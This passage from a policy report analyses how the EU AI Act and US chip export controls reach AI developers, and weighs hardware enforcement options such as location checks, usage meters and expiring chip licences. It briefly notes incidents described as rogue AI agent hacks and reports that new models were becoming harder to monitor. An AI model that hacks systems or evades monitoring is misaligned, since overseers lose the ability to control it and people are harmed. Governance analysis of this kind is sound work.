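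If an American company runs a data centre in Germany, the EU and Germany can claim authority over the site because it is on their territory, and the United States can claim authority over the company. Richardson and colleagues point out that neither claim amounts to control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. European police who entered the building could turn off the machines, but the provider could move a hosted model to another country within hours if it had spare capacity there.

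The two governments' orders could also conflict. The Commission could ask for an American model's weights in order to evaluate it, while Washington forbids the developer to share them with foreigners. American export law covers weights more clearly than it covers ordinary use of a model. The developer would risk a European fine for refusing access and possibly criminal penalties at home for granting it, so it would almost certainly obey Washington. The June order cut off even Britain's AI Security Institute, and European testers would have been no better protected.

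European authorities have more influence over companies that distribute a model and have large businesses in Europe. When an EU ban on "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026, the Commission immediately used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. Article 93 applies to providers, so the Commission would similarly need another legal basis to make an app store or cloud company cut off a developer that refused to comply.

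### The first four months of enforcement

Developers were giving the Commission information before it could fine them. On 31 July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the companies' hacking incidents before making the incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies may have wanted good relations with a regulator that would gain its powers two days later, or they may have been informing every government affected.

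The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler's date seems more likely, because his firm represents developers and 29 August was a Saturday. Some requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

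Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Developers don't have to answer simple requests about AI products, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine them for failing to comply with any request about general-purpose models under Article 91. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, also described the requests as binding. In October she said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

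On 11 September, after a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

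These questions are still open. By December the Commission had not announced a formal evaluation, a request to restrict a model or a fine for a general-purpose model. Three months is not long for an investigation of this kind, and the companies seem to have been cooperating. But the Commission was still gathering facts in November about July's incidents, while Anthropic had switched off Fable five hours after receiving a letter from an American official.

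The Commission has revealed little about its access to models that developers offer only to selected partners. It is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI, but declined to say which versions of their models are available in the EU, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Availability matters because the Commission's right to test a model may depend on the developer having placed it on the European market. If a developer keeps its most dangerous model out of Europe, the Commission may be able to test it only if the developer agrees.

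The AI Office has sources besides the developers. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a complaints tool and a channel for whistleblowers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also report its developer, under a procedure described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three research and advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argued that these sources aren't enough. The Act's most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and the signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

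### How strong is the threat to close the market?

According to Lehdonvirta and colleagues, the EU's power over AI developers comes mainly from its importance as a market. The Commission has used this power against large American companies before. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. In September Google changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services, etailment reports. Google continued to offer its search engine in Europe.

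A developer that left Europe would lose its sales there to competitors. It might also lose multinational customers elsewhere, since a company with offices in Paris and Chicago may want the same model in both. A complete departure is therefore unlikely, but a developer can keep selling older models in Europe and withhold only the newest one.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer earns 20 units of profit from Europe if it sells its newest model there and 15 if it sells only older ones. If the Commission asks for a safeguard that would reduce profit by 3, the developer adds it, because withholding the new model would reduce profit by 5. If the safeguard would reduce profit by 8, the developer withholds the model. The most profit it would give up to release the new model in Europe is therefore 5 units, even though losing access to the whole European market would reduce its profit by 20.

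The Commission therefore has more influence over how a developer serves Europeans than over how it builds models. A filter for European accounts affects only European sales, but slower training or a delayed release would affect sales everywhere, so a developer would rather leave Europe with older models. Article 93's strongest measures also concern a model's availability on the market, while OpenAI's July incident happened during an internal test with an unreleased model. The Commission could ask about that test afterwards, and might have requested measures to reduce the risk, but withdrawing a model from sale doesn't stop its developer from testing it.

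A withdrawal would also hurt Europe, because its businesses would lose a tool that competitors elsewhere could still use, and its security teams would lose help in finding flaws in their own software. Attackers outside Europe could keep using the model against European targets. Withdrawing a model may therefore leave Europe less safe from hacking, which Virkkunen considers the main risk at present, unless other countries do the same. The power makes more sense against harm that a model does to its own users, such as manipulation.

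The threat to withdraw one company's model is fairly credible if competitors offer something similar, because customers can switch. It is much less credible against OpenAI and Anthropic together, and both had serious incidents in the same summer. The Commission might also expect retaliation from the US government, which has so far resisted the Commission's calls for common rules. A restriction on one feature, or a binding promise to improve monitoring, would do Europe less harm, so a developer has more reason to believe the Commission would insist on it.

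Virkkunen is also seeking international rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argues that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and will probably happen again. The Financial Times, in an article summarised by Uuk, reported that Brussels hoped President Trump's losses in the November elections would make a global agreement easier. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw Congress as a possible partner for such talks but expected them to be slow.

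## Chip export controls and enforcement built into hardware

The European Commission has trouble enforcing an order against a developer whose servers are in another country. The United States is in a stronger position because American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and US export law can apply to those chips even when they are abroad. Since 2022 the US government has used that law to keep the best chips from China, a good test of how much control over AI a government gets by controlling compute.

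### Why regulators look to chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard argument for regulating AI through its hardware. People can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects. Large-scale training is *detectable* because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are *excludable*, meaning a seller can keep them from a particular buyer. Computing power is *quantifiable*, so a rule can set a numerical limit on it. A few companies dominate chip production, so a government can restrict the supply by regulating them.

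Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips run at 40% of full speed for 90 days, they do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", so the developer would have extra duties for systemic risk. But a regulator could measure the training run this way only if it knew how many chips the developer used and how close to full speed they ran. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures.

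The supply of AI chips is still very concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough of the fast memory the chips need. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. Chinese developers therefore have no good legal substitute if the US government refuses an export licence.

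### What Washington lets China buy

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they receive the chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to much of the world, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had to clarify that the 2023 requirement was still in force.

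The rules on particular chips have changed even more often. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. It allowed them again in July, and Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue, according to iDNES.cz's *Nvidia výrazně navýšila tržby i zisk, investoři mají přesto obavy*. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the much stronger H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

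In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Sales to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and the government would collect a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An American laboratory had to test every shipment, and the buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

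Many of the H200 chips never reached mainland China. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then restricted imports because it wanted to depend less on American technology. By November around 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, the company gave no reason, and it had earned $2.4 billion from these chips in the previous quarter, only about 2% of its revenue. Blackwell and the newer Rubin chips are still banned.

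Washington has also bargained with its export controls. In November 2025 it suspended for a year the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies owned by firms on its blacklists. In return, China eased its own controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). If chip controls were used for AI safety, the same government would probably weigh them against minerals, revenue and its relations with Beijing.

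### Chips that reach China anyway

Beijing did much of the blocking of H200 sales, so the episode is weak evidence that Washington can prevent a sale that buyer and seller both want. Smuggling is a better test. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to authorise chips over mobile networks, points out that the controls govern sales but don't verify where the chips end up.

On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of a server business in California. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with paperwork that lied about who would use them. In March prosecutors had charged three people over a scheme allegedly worth billions of dollars. *5G CATS* notes that investigators reconstructed the smuggling in such cases from shipping and payment records, months or years after it happened.

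Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, which would be about a quarter of what China got from legal imports and its own factories. This implies that legal imports and domestic production supplied about 1.2 million. If so, smuggled chips made up about a fifth of China's compute at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

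Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but this gap is very large. The Financial Times found sales contracts and other evidence that $1 billion of banned chips reached China in three months of 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

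Researchers have also found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models which suggest that developers trained them on Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The patterns do not show where those chips were, because a Chinese company that rented Blackwells in another country would presumably leave the same patterns.

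The controls may still slow Chinese developers, who have to buy through middlemen. Nvidia also says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. But stopping most sales does not prevent anyone from training a large model if several hundred thousand chips still get through.

### Renting restricted chips in other countries

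Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese company may be able to rent them in Malaysia. BIS had long treated remote use of computing as outside export law, but on 16 November 2026 it issued a rule that covers much of this rental business.

The rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or about 20 other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies to the combined total across "linked" data centres, which share their work. For example, a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s in each of three data centres. Each is below the limit, but if the three train one model together, the rule counts 2,100 chips and the operators need a licence.

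According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule covers chips already installed abroad if the operator starts using them for this purpose. Operators that already provide this much computing power to such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also now requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement, but they must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

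American officials' power over a Malaysian data centre comes from its operator's need for future chip shipments, since they can't shut the site down themselves. An operator that refuses to apply for a licence risks future export restrictions, and a supplier that can't learn enough about an operator's customers has to presume a violation. This threat is fairly credible because Nvidia has more buyers than chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expects no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

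The legal basis is less secure because the rule, like the June order against Anthropic, applies export law to a service that people use remotely. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for all of it, since the agency had itself supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that is still not law. The rule's basis is firmer than the June order's in one respect, because it attaches the licence to physical chips that are plainly exports.

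### The chip-security bills

Congress may soon require the chips to provide some of the missing evidence. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on 4 December that negotiators had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act. Congress had not yet passed the act, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It would also make chipmakers report credible signs of diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access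 to advanced chips. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported in November that the administration had given lawmakers technical advice on the bills to tighten export controls on China but had not endorsed them. A year earlier, Nvidia had kept a similar measure out of the defence act with White House support. Nvidia lost influence in November 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and returned 11 days later amid questions about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under investigation over possible export control violations. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

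A fourth bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, passed the Senate in May and went to the House. It would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. This could raise the chance of catching smugglers without changing the chips.

### Location checks

In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number shows that nobody recorded the reply earlier. The server measures how long the exchange took.

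Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a round trip between a server and a chip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 100*t* km away. A 10-millisecond round trip puts it within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, this rules out southern China, which is roughly 2,000 km away. A cautious regulator might allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond. This would raise the limit to 1,500 km, which still excludes China.

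Passing the message through another computer only adds delay, so it can't make a distant chip seem closer. But a slow reply leaves many possible locations. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a server in Singapore, might take 25 milliseconds to reply over a busy or indirect connection. A chip anywhere within 2,500 km of the server, including in southern China, could take just as long. Adding servers narrows the possible area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance set by each server's measured delay.

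Location verification, which estimates where a chip is from how long it takes to reply to servers, is the cheapest of the hardware proposals. Ansari cites an estimate that it would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could sign the replies. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was building optional software, starting with Blackwell chips, that estimates location this way using Nvidia's own servers, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

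That software, now called Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 processors, a small share of those in use. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it for government audits, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. A few weeks earlier, Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) had reported that the software did not share locations with Nvidia or the US government by default. Nvidia has not disclosed a penalty for companies that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

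The check works only if the chip replies, which is its main weakness. A smuggler can leave the software off, but a chip may also fail to reply because it is broken or in a warehouse. Officials would then have to send an inspector. Nvidia also inspects customers' sites, and Huang said the company had counted every unit at Megaspeed. When Infobae's article appeared, Nvidia would not say whether it had carried out the return visits it promised in December 2025.

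### Reporting how chips are used

Cloud companies already record chip-hours, electricity use and network traffic to run their businesses and bill customers. A regulator could ask for these records now, at little extra cost. Ansari describes software that identified AI training from such data with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work, and the records don't cover chips that a company runs in its own building.

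A meter inside the chip could cover those too. The H100 already counts operations and memory use, but these counters are meant for debugging, and the chip's firmware gives access to them. They might be enough for a cooperative company. One tougher design would scatter 10,000 security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%, so space is not the obstacle.

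Another design seals the AI chip in an enclosure with a separate guard processor that checks everything going in and out. One enclosure would be easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but a single failure would defeat the design, and nobody has established how much the design would slow the chip.

No working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that chips with the meter would take another four years to become widespread. On that estimate, if work began in December 2026, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

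### Limits on linking chips

Training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange results. A government could therefore let chips communicate quickly within a small approved group, or "pod", and only slowly with chips outside it. People could still use each pod for ordinary work, but combining hundreds of pods for a large training run would be hard. BIS once asked for comments on limiting communication outside the pod to one gigabyte per second.

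Suppose two pods train a model together over a link of that speed, and the model has a trillion weights at one byte each. Sending a full set of updates takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. That makes training impractical if the pods have to exchange updates every few seconds, but it adds less than 3% to the time if they can work separately for ten hours between exchanges.

Developers are learning to train models with fewer exchanges between chips, which makes this limit less useful every year. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but no chip with a built-in limit exists yet, and the methods will probably have improved by the time one does. A tight limit would also hurt scientists who link chips for climate or drug research.

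### Licences that expire

A chip with an expiring licence stops working unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. In the most detailed design that Ansari describes, the chip stores a usage allowance that falls as it runs. To renew the allowance, the chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number with its private key, and the chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its permanent memory. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up. If the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops working. Another proposal would instead slow the chip to 1% of its normal speed.

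A chip smuggled into China works only until its allowance runs out, and the authority doesn't have to find it or persuade anyone to switch it off.

With a 30-day licence, an operator could keep running its chips for up to 30 days after the authority decided to stop it. A one-day licence would reduce that delay to at most a day, but if the licensing service failed for more than a day, every chip that depended on it would stop, including those in hospitals and banks.

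Parts of the technology for building enforcement into chips exist. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, and the H100 can prove which firmware it is running. But these products protect ordinary commercial customers, and none has had to withstand attack by a government that has the chip in its own laboratory. Sastry and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

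The table summarises the proposals, using Ansari's assessments for technical readiness and cost.

| Mechanism | What exists | What is missing | Cost or time | Who holds the keys or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Nvidia's software; protected keys in recent chips | A consequence for chips that don't reply | Under $1 million over several years | Nvidia's servers now; a regulator could run its own |
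| Usage reports from clouds | Billing and network records | Chips outside the cloud; tests against disguise | Low, since companies already collect the data | Cloud companies |
| Meter on the chip | Counters meant for debugging | A tamper-resistant prototype | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread | Chipmaker or regulator |
| Limit on linking | Fast links within pods | The limit itself | No estimate given | Whoever approves the pods |
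| Expiring licence | Paid feature-unlocking; firmware checks | Protection against a capable state | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread | Chipmaker, one government or several |

### Old chips, better methods and scattered sites

The new circuits cannot be added to chips that have already left the factory. Software can check the location of some older chips, but only if their owners install it. According to Holland & Knight (2026), BIS's May 2026 guidance also allowed "bona fide" data centres, until further notice, to keep using and servicing chips they already had.

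Rapid growth in computing power reduces this problem. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, today's chips would make up 40% of it after one year, 16% after two and less than 3% after four. There would soon be too few of them to train the most advanced models, but they could still train models as capable as today's.

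Those models will also take less compute to train. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate), a run that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. A fixed limit would let through increasingly capable models. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs, and suggest in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that experts regularly lower the limit. Each reduction would subject more companies and more ordinary work to the limit, and make it harder to police.

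Developers can keep each training run under a compute limit by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, by training on a larger model's answers (distillation), or by giving the model more compute when it answers queries. A customer can also split a job among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole. Regulators could combine the companies' records, but this would require cooperation between countries that may be competing for the business.

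Determined owners may tamper with the chips too. Security researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the protected areas of ordinary processors. Ansari argues that hardware controls should aim to make tampering detectable by inspectors, because preventing a state from tampering is unrealistic. That is reasonable where inspectors can visit, but they can't visit the places where smuggled chips are kept.

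### Who could misuse a shutdown power

Whoever holds the signing key for expiring licences can stop a data centre by refusing to renew its licence. If Nvidia holds the key, a private company can shut down its customers' data centres, and the US government can order it to. If the US government holds the key, every foreign buyer depends on American export policy, which has changed several times in two years for the H20 and H200 chips alone. Anyone who stole the key could license smuggled chips indefinitely, and the licensing authority might have to replace the chips, because the matching public key is fixed in them.

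Several governments could share the power to approve renewals, with the voting rule determining how many it takes to shut down a data centre. Suppose five governments each hold part of the key. If all five have to approve a renewal, any one of them can shut down a data centre by withholding its approval. If a majority is enough, three have to refuse. If one approval is enough, all five have to refuse, so an operator needs only one friendly government. Researchers have proposed requiring approval from all or a majority of a group of governments, but nobody has built such a system or settled who would belong to the group.

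Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power, leaks of commercial secrets and threats to privacy among the main risks of governing compute. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the controls periodically, and using them in advance only when the risk justifies it. A court could add some protection by hearing an appeal before a licence lapsed, though short licences would leave it little time.

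In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would check the chips and how those checkers would keep the information secure. They compare the likely resistance with Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way in, so no court decided whether a company must provide such access.

Foreign buyers are already suspicious. China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors after American politicians called for location checks, although Nvidia denies that its chips have any. A real shutdown mechanism would give other countries a much better reason to buy Huawei's chips once they are good enough, which would weaken the concentrated supply that the control depends on. This objection applies more strongly to expiring licences than to location checks, because location checks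 can't stop anyone's work.

### Blocking a workload without judging the model

A chip can count operations, report its location or run only with a valid licence, but none of this shows whether a model is safe to release. A limit on compute treats two training runs alike if they use the same number of chips for the same 90 days, even if one model is meant to predict the shapes of proteins and the other to find flaws in banking software. It would also miss a small, specialised model that is dangerous but uses little compute.

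This makes a chip-level control useful for carrying out a decision made on other grounds. If a government has ordered a pause on all training above a certain size, the chips can help enforce it without anyone examining the models, but the government needs other information to decide when to order the pause. An expiring licence would presumably have stayed valid throughout the July attack on Hugging Face, because nobody yet knew of a reason to withhold it.

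A protected area on future chips might be able to certify that a developer ran a particular safety test on a particular model and got a particular result, without revealing the weights. Ansari says this still needs research, partly because current protected areas can't cover the many chips a frontier model uses. Someone would also have to choose the test and decide what result was good enough.

Hardware controls are weakest when model weights are released. A licence that blocks training on a large cluster can't stop an employee from uploading existing weights, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.
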